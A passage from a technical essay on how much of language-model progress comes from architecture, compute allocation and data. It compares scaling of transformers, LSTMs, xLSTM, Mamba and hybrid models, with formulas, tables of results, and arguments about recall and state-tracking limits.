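$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $Y$ the year of publication, with $Y_0$ a reference year. The rates $g$ and $h$ describe how fast methods improve. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of 22,000, or even 10,000, anywhere in their data. They also attribute more of the progress to compute than to algorithms, since training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years.

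To isolate the transformer's effect, they allowed its loss to be lower than other models' by a fixed percentage. The best fit was 4.6 per cent, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7). (An earlier experiment by Hernandez and Brown had found a gain of 61 over a 2014 design for English–French translation.) A fixed percentage makes the gain nearly the same at every scale, 6.6 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 7.2 at $10^{25}$, so this method was unlikely to reveal that the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

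Better methods are also hard to separate from larger budgets when both arrived together. Estimates like these assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill argues that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower, according to a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

### Changing one component at a time

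In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained their own models to find out which changes had produced the gains. They began with ablations, each replacing one component of a transformer with 3.6 million weights with an older version. They measured the gain from the newer component as the compute it saved in reaching a loss of 5.3.

| From | To | Gain |
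|---|---|---|
| Normalising after attention and the MLP | Normalising before them | 1.87 |
| SGD, a simple optimiser | AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight | 1.67 |
| Fixed position vectors made from waves | Rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys | 1.44 |
| GELU, an older curve in the MLP | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean | 1.09 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |

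Multiplying such gains overstates progress. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that reverts the normalisation, position encoding, MLP curve and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains suggests that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers compare putting one old component in a modern transformer to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in its original car. The older components had worked reasonably well together.

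Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer also gave a smaller gain than the individual improvements would suggest. Multiplying them gives a gain of 21.7, but the measured gain at a loss of 5.3 was 7.9. Even with generous allowances for changes they didn't test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100 at this scale, far less than 22,000.

### Why the gain grows with compute

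They then trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20 million. They used the same web text and tokenizer for both, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the rest.

| Design | Exponent | Coefficient |
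|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The transformer's reducible loss therefore falls faster as compute grows. To turn this into a gain, suppose an LSTM uses compute $C$ and a transformer reaches the same loss with compute $C'$. Write $\alpha$ and $A_T$ for the transformer's exponent and coefficient, and $\beta$ and $A_L$ for the LSTM's. Equal loss means

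$$A_T\,C'^{-\alpha} = A_L\,C^{-\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C' = \left(\frac{A_T}{A_L}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\beta/\alpha}$$

and the gain is

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{A_L}{A_T}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

With the measured exponents, the gain grows as $C^{0.28}$, where $0.28 = 1 - 0.067/0.093$, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be constant.

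The measurements follow this pattern. The gain rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4, while the reducible loss fell from 3.4 to 2.5. According to the fits, that reduction takes $(3.4/2.5)^{1/0.093}$, or about 27, times as much compute for the transformer and $(3.4/2.5)^{1/0.067}$, or about 98, times as much for the LSTM. The gain should therefore grow by a factor of 98/27, or about 3.6, and the measured factor was 3.7. Extrapolated to the compute typical of notable models in 2017, when the transformer appeared, the gain is about 77.

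By contrast, the later changes to the transformer raised its exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the choice of optimiser made little difference to the exponent either. If the fits hold at larger scales, small models could also get most of the benefit of eight years of refinements, while most of the benefit of the original switch from LSTMs required large models.

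### How to divide the compute

Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value depends strongly on scale. This change was to how developers split a fixed compute budget between model size and training text, not to the architecture. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on making the model larger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally.

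Kaplan's team had worked with small models and left the embedding weights out of its counts. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) comes close to one of Kaplan's fits by leaving the last layer out of the model size and using the same long warm-up, in which the learning rate rises over the first 1.57 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. The way researchers count also changes how fast loss seems to fall, even when all the models are transformers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan reported an exponent of 0.057 for loss against compute without embeddings, while the Chinchilla figures, for total compute, are 0.155 to 0.178.

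To calculate the cost of following Kaplan's rule, Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann's fitted law as the truth:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

With a budget of $10^{23}$ FLOP, their formulas give the following.

| Rule | Weights | Training tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 222 billion | 75 billion | 0.43 |
| Chinchilla | 15 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.31 |

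Chinchilla's rule would reach the same loss as Kaplan's with only $1.4\times10^{22}$ FLOP, about a seventh of the compute. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the scale of early experiments, the two rules give almost the same loss, so Kaplan's rule wasted much compute only as budgets grew.

The penalty in practice was probably smaller than this calculation suggests. Kaplan's rule gives about 0.3 tokens per weight here, while OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large 2020 model, on about 1.7. Ho and colleagues estimate that the correction yields a 1.75-fold gain for a model like GPT-2 and a fourfold gain for Google's PaLM, which used far more than $10^{23}$ FLOP.

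### Adding up the gains to 2023

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7. That leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else, including mixture-of-experts, for which they took a factor of 2 from other papers. Measured in doublings, the switch makes up 72 per cent of the total.

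The factor of 352 is for a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule, which divides compute poorly between model size and data. The LSTM's curve follows the best result at each level of compute, so it doesn't have this disadvantage. A transformer with a well-divided budget would gain a factor of $352 \times 3.7$, or about 1,300, from the change of design alone.

The gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. The equation above starts from the LSTM's compute. If we start from the transformer's, the exponent becomes $\alpha/\beta - 1$, which is 0.39 for the modern transformer and 0.33 for the retro one. Using the published fits, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute to match a retro transformer trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP. But a retro transformer could match an LSTM trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP using about 1/220 of the LSTM's compute. Both gains come from the same pair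 of curves, and the higher one agrees with the estimate for 2023.

The compute figure for 2023, roughly $10^{22}$ FLOP, comes from a trend line through notable models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 1,000 times as much. If the curves continued that far, the transformer's gain would be even larger, but nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale to check.

### Progress against which baseline?

When a gain grows with scale, researchers can measure rapid algorithmic progress in years when nobody invents anything. Suppose developers train the same modern transformer with mixture-of-experts every year and increase only its compute. On the trend line that Gundlach and colleagues use, compute grows 4.2-fold a year. The gain over an LSTM then grows by a factor of $4.2^{0.39}$, or about 1.75, every year, so someone who used the LSTM as a baseline would report exponential progress in algorithms. The gain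 over a transformer without mixture-of-experts stays at a factor of 2, so someone who used that baseline would report no progress.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to compare the total gain from 2017 to 2025 with what it would have been at fixed compute. The gain is 21,400 along the actual path of compute, but only 155 at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP. Almost all of the 155 comes from replacing the LSTM.

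Forethought also disputes the constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts. It cites two scaling studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$, both growing with compute. The estimates differ considerably, but either would make mixture-of-experts another improvement that mainly helps large models. Gundlach and colleagues left the question to future work, so their finding that later changes hardly affected the exponent applies only to the changes they tested.

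### How far to trust the extrapolation

The evidence that the gain grows is better than the evidence for any particular number. A gap that widens from 7.9 to 29 is a direct measurement, but the figure of 352 depends on extending two curves far beyond the data. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ FLOP, and earlier for the LSTMs, and describes the extrapolation as heroic. (It was discussing an earlier version of the paper, with estimates up to $10^{23}$ FLOP.)

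Small errors in the exponents make a large difference over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the predicted loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP the same, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper, which used the same study design, had a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

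The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They say that more extensive tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling. They took most of their settings from a 2017 paper but turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Turning it off lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in an LSTM with about 3.3 million weights. On their fitted curve, that improvement would otherwise take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the entire compute gap between the LSTM and the transformer at a loss of 5.3. Other settings might have similarly large effects.

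The two designs also grew differently. The transformers became deeper as they became wider, reaching 16 layers at a width of 256, while the LSTM always had one layer. At the LSTM's largest width, 384, the embedding table has $50{,}257 \times 384$ weights, or 19.3 million, while the recurrent layer has only about 1.2 million. So the LSTM's curve mostly describes models with almost all their weights in the embedding table. A much wider LSTM would have most of its weights in the recurrent layer, and its loss might fall at a different rate. Gundlach and colleagues also tested two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse at every size and had a lower exponent, so extra depth alone doesn't close the gap.

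Other choices may have favoured either the transformer or the LSTM. The LSTM's training traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes connections between more distant tokens harder to learn. But every text was only 128 tokens long, and transformers may have a greater advantage on texts of more than 1,000 tokens. Counting FLOP also leaves out the time transformers save on parallel chips.

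Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Their total is about 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, and better training text could account for some of the difference. Epoch AI suspects that data explains much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. It also thinks data better explains why models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

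### Does architecture usually change the exponent?

Earlier studies mostly suggest that architecture doesn't change the scaling exponent. According to Gundlach and colleagues' review, Hestness and colleagues (2017) found that loss fell with more data at the same rate in LSTMs and in recurrent highway networks, another recurrent design. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference among several kinds of transformer and mixtures of transformer and LSTM. Theorists have tended to derive the exponent from the structure of the data, which would make it the same for every reasonable architecture.

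These results are less of a contradiction than they seem, because both experiments measured how loss falls with data, not compute, and neither compared a pure LSTM with a pure transformer. The closest precedent, a study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol (2021), found a steeper exponent for transformers than for LSTMs. Together with a study of very small text models, it makes a difference in exponents likely for the classic LSTM, but the two studies don't show that recurrent networks in general scale worse.

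### A recurrent model with eight more years of work

The LSTM in these experiments is a design that would have been available in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues excluded versions developed after 2018, which makes sense for reconstructing history. But if the transformer had never been invented, developers would presumably have kept improving the LSTM, so the transformer's gain over a 2012 design probably overstates what the field would have lost without attention.

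The xLSTM, the only design without self-attention in Raschka's gallery, gives some idea of the alternative to transformers. Its layers keep a matrix as memory and, unlike the original LSTM, can process a training text in parallel. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers in 672 training runs, using the same training recipe and data for both designs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion weights, and the runs used between $2.8\times10^{18}$ and $8.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP, so the largest reached the scale of the 2023 estimate without extrapolation.

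The xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute across the whole range. Beck and colleagues attribute this to attention, which takes up a considerable part of a transformer's compute on texts as long as theirs (8,192 tokens). The xLSTM can use that compute for more weights, so its best model for a given amount of compute is larger. When they plotted loss against size for the best models of both designs, the points fell close to a single line, so the xLSTM's advantage came from its larger size, and the two designs performed about equally well at the same size.

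This result may not mean that the transformer is now the worse design. Several of the researchers also developed the xLSTM, and they took their training recipe from an earlier xLSTM model. The transformer was a plain version in the style of Meta's Llama 2, without mixture-of-experts or the more efficient forms of attention that most developers now use. Beck and colleagues also compared only loss, and didn't test whether models with the same loss could do the same tasks, such as exact retrieval.

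Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute the whole gain over the LSTM to attention. The xLSTM alternates recurrent layers with MLPs, as a transformer alternates attention with MLPs. Beck and colleagues say the crucial difference between the two is the operation that moves information between positions. The xLSTM can match the transformer's loss at up to 7 billion weights, while a single-layer LSTM falls behind before 30 million. So some of the gain must come from the parts the two newer designs share, or from how developers train them.

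## Do different architectures learn the same abilities from the same data?

If an xLSTM and a transformer can reach the same loss, the choice between them may stop mattering once both have had enough training. James Betker (2023) claimed this in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. On a given dataset, he wrote, almost "every model with enough weights and training time converges to the same point". In his examples, which are image generators, large convolutional networks and transformers produced the same images, and so did models that build an image piece by piece and models that gradually remove noise. He concluded that only the dataset determines a model's behaviour, and that the architecture and optimiser are just ways to apply compute to that dataset efficiently.

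This is compatible with the transformer's large efficiency advantage over the LSTM, because Betker's claim is about the result of training, not how efficiently a model reaches it. But his post has no measurements, and its conditions make the claim hard to refute. If two models still differ, someone can always say that one needed more weights or training. A more useful test is whether the gap between two architectures closes as training continues.

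### Similar representations

*Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader claim that as models grow, their internal vectors become more alike even if the models learned from different data, because all the data comes from the same world. Betker, by contrast, would expect different datasets to produce different models, but both claims imply that architecture matters little.

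For one test, Huh gave captioned pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and 11 language models, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes. The vision models got the pictures and the language models got the captions. The vectors of a vision model and a language model aren't directly comparable, but a researcher can check whether both models place the same items close together. The main measure takes the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in each model and counts how many the two models have in common:

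$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

$N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in models A and B. With 1,000 items and $k=10$, two unrelated models would overlap by about 1 per cent. Huh found that similarity rose steadily as the models became more powerful.

Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four researchers, objected in Quanta Magazine that the pictures and captions in this dataset contain very similar information by design, while much of what people see is hard to put into words. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that many measures of overall similarity give unrelated vectors a score above zero, and that this chance score grows with the width of the models. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two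 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeating the whole procedure with the captions shuffled among the pictures and using the results as a baseline. The trend towards overall similarity then largely disappeared. The overlap between neighbours remained significant, but the distances to those neighbours did not converge. Two models might agree that a wolf is among the things closest to a dog but disagree about how close it is. A follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), compares relations across the whole set of items as well as among neighbours. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the follow-up also found that the trend with model size weakens when the comparison requires a closer match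 in distances.

There is reasonable evidence that different models organise concepts in partly similar ways, but this is only weak evidence that they have the same abilities. For example, two models can both represent dogs as similar to wolves even if only one of them can repeat a phone number from the previous page.

### The same text in the same order

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of a transformer with 160 million weights, a Mamba model with 130 million, and an RWKV model with 169 million. RWKV is a recurrent design that can be trained in parallel. They trained six copies of each model and gave matching copies of the three designs the same sequences in the same order. Each copy trained for 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens, or 2.1 billion tokens in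 total.

The researchers then recorded the log probability that each model assigned to about 78,000 words in sentences that were not in the training data. From step 80, after only 42 million tokens, the correlation between any two models was at least 0.93, whether or not they shared an architecture.

They also tried to predict these log-probabilities from three simple measures: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words in a large body of text, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. This analysis included larger transformers trained by others, with up to 12 billion weights. The share of variance that the three measures together explained peaked early in training, at up to 98 per cent, when the models had learned little beyond which words are common. It then fell sharply but stayed above 50 per cent, even in the largest models.

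The drop was greatest in the largest models, which by then already did better on standard tests than the small ones. The simple measures therefore explain least about the most capable models. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the main influence on the phases models go through in training. That seems right for the early phases, but they trained their Mamba and RWKV models on very little text by current standards.

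Similar word probabilities don't imply equal abilities, because an ability may depend on very few tokens. Suppose two models give identical probabilities to 990 tokens out of 1,000, and the other ten are the digits of a phone number that appeared earlier in the text. One model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99, while the other gives it the 0.1 expected by chance. Their average losses differ by only 0.023. If the models' log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 2.5, their correlation is still above 0.99. Yet the first model would reproduce the whole number 90 per cent of the time, and the second would do so once in ten billion attempts. Michaelov and colleagues' test could hardly have detected such a difference, since it used single sentences as context.

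### What a fixed memory cannot copy

For one ability, simple counting shows that architectures must differ. Suppose a recurrent model reads a string of $n$ tokens and then has to reproduce it. After the last token, the model has no access to the string except through its memory. A memory of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible states, and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^n$ different strings. If there are more strings than states, at least two strings leave the memory in the same state. The model then gives the same output for both, so it gets at least one wrong. To reproduce every string it needs

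$$2^b \ge V^n, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \le \frac{b}{\log_2 V}$$

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, $\log_2 V$ is 15.6. A model with one million bits of memory therefore fails on some strings longer than roughly 64,000 tokens. Past that length, each extra token divides the share of strings it can get right by 50,257, so the model soon fails on nearly all of them.

More training can't remove this limit. A larger memory raises it, but any memory of fixed size has one. A transformer avoids it because its memory grows with the text. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, an attention layer with shared keys and values needs 128 megabytes, and a recurrent layer in the report's model needs about one, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Allen Institute for AI.

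The limit applies to arbitrary strings, and ordinary text is easier to store because it's partly predictable. At a loss of 2.0, a token carries about 2.9 bits of new information, so a million bits could in principle hold about 350,000 tokens of such text. The calculation also assumes perfect use of memory, and real recurrent models use theirs far less efficiently.

### Phone books and exam questions

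*Repeat After Me* (Samy Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) argues that transformers copy better than state-space models. Its Phonebook task gives a model a list of invented names and numbers, then asks for one person's number. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at Nvidia ran this task on much larger models in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion weights, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens and with the same training settings.

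The transformer answered almost perfectly for phone books up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. The Mamba models began to fail beyond about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the right places, so the memory contained some information about each entry. When the researchers named the person before showing the list, so that the model needed to keep only one number, accuracy improved but still fell before the phone book reached 4,096 tokens.

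The Mamba-2 model has 56 layers, each with a memory of about a million numbers. At 16 bits per number, that makes roughly 940 million bits, enough by the counting argument for about 50 million tokens of the model's 256,000-token vocabulary. So a shortage of bits can't be the reason. The cause is more likely to be how the model writes to its memory and reads from it. The keys that label stored values have 128 entries, so at most 128 keys can be mutually perpendicular. When the model stores more than 128 items, the keys overlap and the values start to mix.

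Waleffe and colleagues found a gap in general knowledge between architectures, but it mostly closed. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. In the standard format, a model gets the question with four answers labelled A to D and predicts the right letter. In the cloze format, it gets only the question, and researchers check which answer's text it assigns the highest probability. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with five worked examples for MMLU and none for the other tests.

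| Test | Training tokens | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, standard format | 1.1 trillion | 46.3 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 1.1 trillion | 39.2 | 38.2 |
| MMLU, standard format | 3.5 trillion | 50.1 | 48.7 |
| Average of five other tests | 3.5 trillion | 68.1 | 70.6 |

The cloze results suggest that both models had learned about the same facts from 1.1 trillion tokens. Mamba-2 had more trouble with the format, in which the model must connect the right answer to its letter. Waleffe and colleagues think attention is especially good at moving information in this way. With three times as much text, Mamba-2 learned the format too, as Betker would predict. (The longer runs also used a larger batch and a higher learning rate.)

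On Phonebook, however, training on three times as much general text did not remove Mamba-2's failures. The researchers expect that training specifically on phone books would help, so part of that gap may also depend on data.

Exact recall matters for more than phone books, because programs reuse variable names and stories reuse characters' names. According to Merrill and colleagues, *Zoology*, by Simran Arora and colleagues, attributes most of the difference in loss between linear recurrent networks and transformers to recall from the context. Induction heads perform this kind of recall in transformers.

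### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

Transformers are weak at a different kind of task, which researchers call state tracking. In one example, a program has five variables that hold the numbers 0 to 4, and every line swaps the values of two of them. To predict the value of a variable after the last line, a model has to combine all the swaps in the right order. The order matters because the same swaps can give different results. If a ball is under the first of three cups, swapping the cups in the first two positions and then those in the last two moves the ball to the third position. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to the second.

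A recurrent network can apply each swap to its memory as it reads the line. A transformer processes all the lines at once and has a fixed number of layers. It could apply one swap per layer, but then 32 layers would handle only 32 swaps. It would be faster to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But longer programs would still need more layers.

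William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this more precise in 2023 by proving that a transformer predicting a single token can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. The swapping problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class that allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists think NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track swaps in programs of every length, though it may still be able to track them in short programs.

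Not every recurrent design avoids this limit. Mamba's update is so restricted that it also stays within TC⁰, according to earlier work that Merrill and colleagues cite. Their own model uses Gated DeltaNet, a close relative of the Kimi Delta Attention in the first section. Apart from fading, its update multiplies the old memory by $I - \beta k k^\top$, and the usual version keeps $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Merrill and colleagues allow values up to 2. With $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the two upper limits give

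$$I - kk^\top = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the memory contains 3 and 7, the first matrix replaces both with their average, 5, which erases their original order. The second matrix turns (3, 7) into (7, 3), the swap that state tracking requires.

Merrill and colleagues trained small models on short programs to test these predictions. The transformer's accuracy on state tracking fell quickly as programs got longer, while the Gated DeltaNet model stayed nearly perfect. With the narrower range of $\beta$, the recurrent model got about 22 per cent right on programs with 128 updates, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five values.

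The result reversed when the task was to look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones. The transformer was nearly perfect, while the recurrent model got 83 per cent right on lists of 64 entries and 68 per cent on lists of 128. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Eight 16-bit numbers could store a list of 128 entries, so this failure doesn't come from the counting limit either.

### Writing out the steps

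The limit on state tracking applies to a transformer that must answer immediately. If it first writes out intermediate results, it runs all its layers again for every token it writes. For the swapping program, it could write down the five values after each line. Each new set of values depends only on the previous set and one more swap, which a fixed number of layers can handle. A program of 1,000 lines then needs thousands of tokens, but no extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that, in theory, transformers can carry out any computation if they may write as many intermediate steps as they need. Training still has to produce a model that chooses useful steps and makes few mistakes in them.

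Written reasoning steps don't remove the copying limit in the same way. A recurrent model produces these steps from its memory, so they can't contain anything about the original string that the memory has already lost. To recover that information, the model would need to be given the string again. A transformer can access both the original string and its written steps, and the proofs that written steps allow any computation rely on this kind of recall.

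### Keeping a few attention layers

Since attention is good at recall and some recurrent layers are good at state tracking, developers have tried combining the two. In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues built a hybrid with 8 billion weights, 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 MLP layers and only four attention layers. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the transformer they compared it with on all 12 of their standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. A version trained further on long texts answered Phonebook questions perfectly in contexts of more than 150,000 tokens. Mamba-2 has the same theoretical limits on state tracking as Mamba, so better state tracking probably doesn't explain these gains.

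Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, varied the share of attention layers while holding the training data fixed. They trained 72 models, with 340 million or 1.3 billion weights, using six kinds of linear layer. As the share of attention layers changed, average scores on ordinary language tests hardly moved, but recall varied a great deal. On RULER, a set of tests that involve finding and combining information in long texts, the larger models without attention scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, while a full transformer scored about 0.42. With one attention layer for every three linear ones, most designs came close to the transformer's score or exceeded it.

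But adding a few attention layers doesn't give every design good recall. RetNet, whose memory fades at a fixed rate, had almost no recall even in hybrids. Designs that learn what to forget did best. Wang and colleagues didn't test texts longer than 4,096 tokens.

Developers of large hybrids have chosen similar proportions. Attention makes up about an eighth of the sequence layers in Jamba, an early hybrid from 2024, and a quarter in Kimi Linear, Olmo Hybrid and Qwen3.5. Nvidia used 15 per cent in Nemotron 3 Nano and 8 per cent in Nemotron-H.

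Olmo Hybrid is the closest thing to a controlled test at a large scale. Merrill and colleagues started with the design of Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion weights, in which three quarters of the attention layers are limited to a window of 4,096 tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, kept the other attention layers, and made a few small changes to the model's shape and training. They then trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid needed 49 per cent fewer training tokens to match Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy and 35 per cent fewer to match its loss on web text.

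In smaller experiments that changed only the architecture, Merrill and colleagues found no clear difference in how fast loss falls with scale. With the scaling exponents held equal, the coefficient on the data-dependent part of the loss was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If nothing else differed, the transformer would need about $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, or 1.8, times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same loss. The hybrid's advantage is less certain at equal compute. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, they project that its loss would be 0.042 lower, with an interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

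Merrill and colleagues suggest that state tracking explains the savings. In their theory, language consists of many separate tasks, and a model that has no compact way to do some of them must store many individual cases instead, which takes more data. One of their own experiments counts against this. At a billion weights, a hybrid with the narrower range of $\beta$, which had failed at tracking swaps, did as well on language tests as the full version (0.667 and 0.669 bits per byte, where lower is better). The savings may therefore come from something else about Gated DeltaNet, such as more stable training.

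Average scores also don't show what a model loses without attention. In the same experiments, a pure Gated DeltaNet model with a billion weights scored 0.677, slightly better than the transformer's 0.682 (lower is better). The differences are much larger on long texts. The table gives RULER scores in per cent for published models, by length of text in thousands of tokens. Falcon Mamba is a pure recurrent model about as large as Olmo Hybrid and trained on about as many tokens.

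| Model | Share of attention layers | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba | None | 68.2 | 23.8 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 15% | 96.2 | 93.8 | 90.3 | 85.9 |
| Kimi Linear | 25% | 88.5 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 25% | 92.7 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 85.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 100%, mostly with a window | 94.9 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 67.8 |

These models learned from different data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The smaller controlled experiments give reason to expect Falcon Mamba's collapse, but its developers may also have trained it less on long texts. Part of Olmo Hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 comes from a different way of adapting the model to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3 in the same comparison.

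The hybrid's advantage did not carry over to every ability. Merrill and colleagues gave the hybrid most of the further training that turns Olmo 3 into an assistant, with nearly the same data. After the last stage, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, the hybrid was still ahead on MMLU, at 73.6 per cent against 69.1. But on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, it scored 10.2 per cent against Olmo 3's 20.4. The gap was much smaller at an earlier stage, when both models wrote long reasoning before answering and the hybrid scored 55.2 against 57.6. The researchers had developed this training for the transformer, and the hybrid's results were sensitive to the software settings used to run it. They expect that data adapted to the hybrid would improve its reasoning. If so, the best training data depends partly on the architecture.

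## How much progress came from better data rather than better models?

Most estimates of progress in language models don't separate better data from better models. Forecasters attribute part of the improvement to growth in compute and call the rest algorithmic progress. In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this name is misleading because much of the improvement comes from data.

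Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He calls their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data included a great deal of synthetic text written by other models, with mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions much like those in the benchmarks. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still be better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, an ability that nobody tests.

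This comparison doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3 was also trained on more text, which takes more compute for a model of the same size. Millidge has no measurements of how much each difference matters, and says his case rests on experience. As a test, he proposed training architectures from 2022 and 2025 on data from both years with equal compute. He expected most of the gain to come from the datasets.

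Epoch AI thinks the strongest part of the argument concerns synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of BERT, an older language model, with about 3 per cent of its training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT learned to imitate. Epoch AI doubts that data can explain all the progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

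### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public corpus and a published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser, initialisation and hyperparameters, but not the data). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest is UltraFineWeb, which is far larger, draws on the whole web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

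Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations once with $3.16\times10^{18}$ FLOP. To see how scores rise with compute, they also trained models at five budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP, with at least three runs per point. Every model had the same tokenizer and context length. At each budget, they looked for the best division of compute between model size and amount of text, and they tuned the learning rate for most recipes. For OLMo-2, they used its developers' published values.

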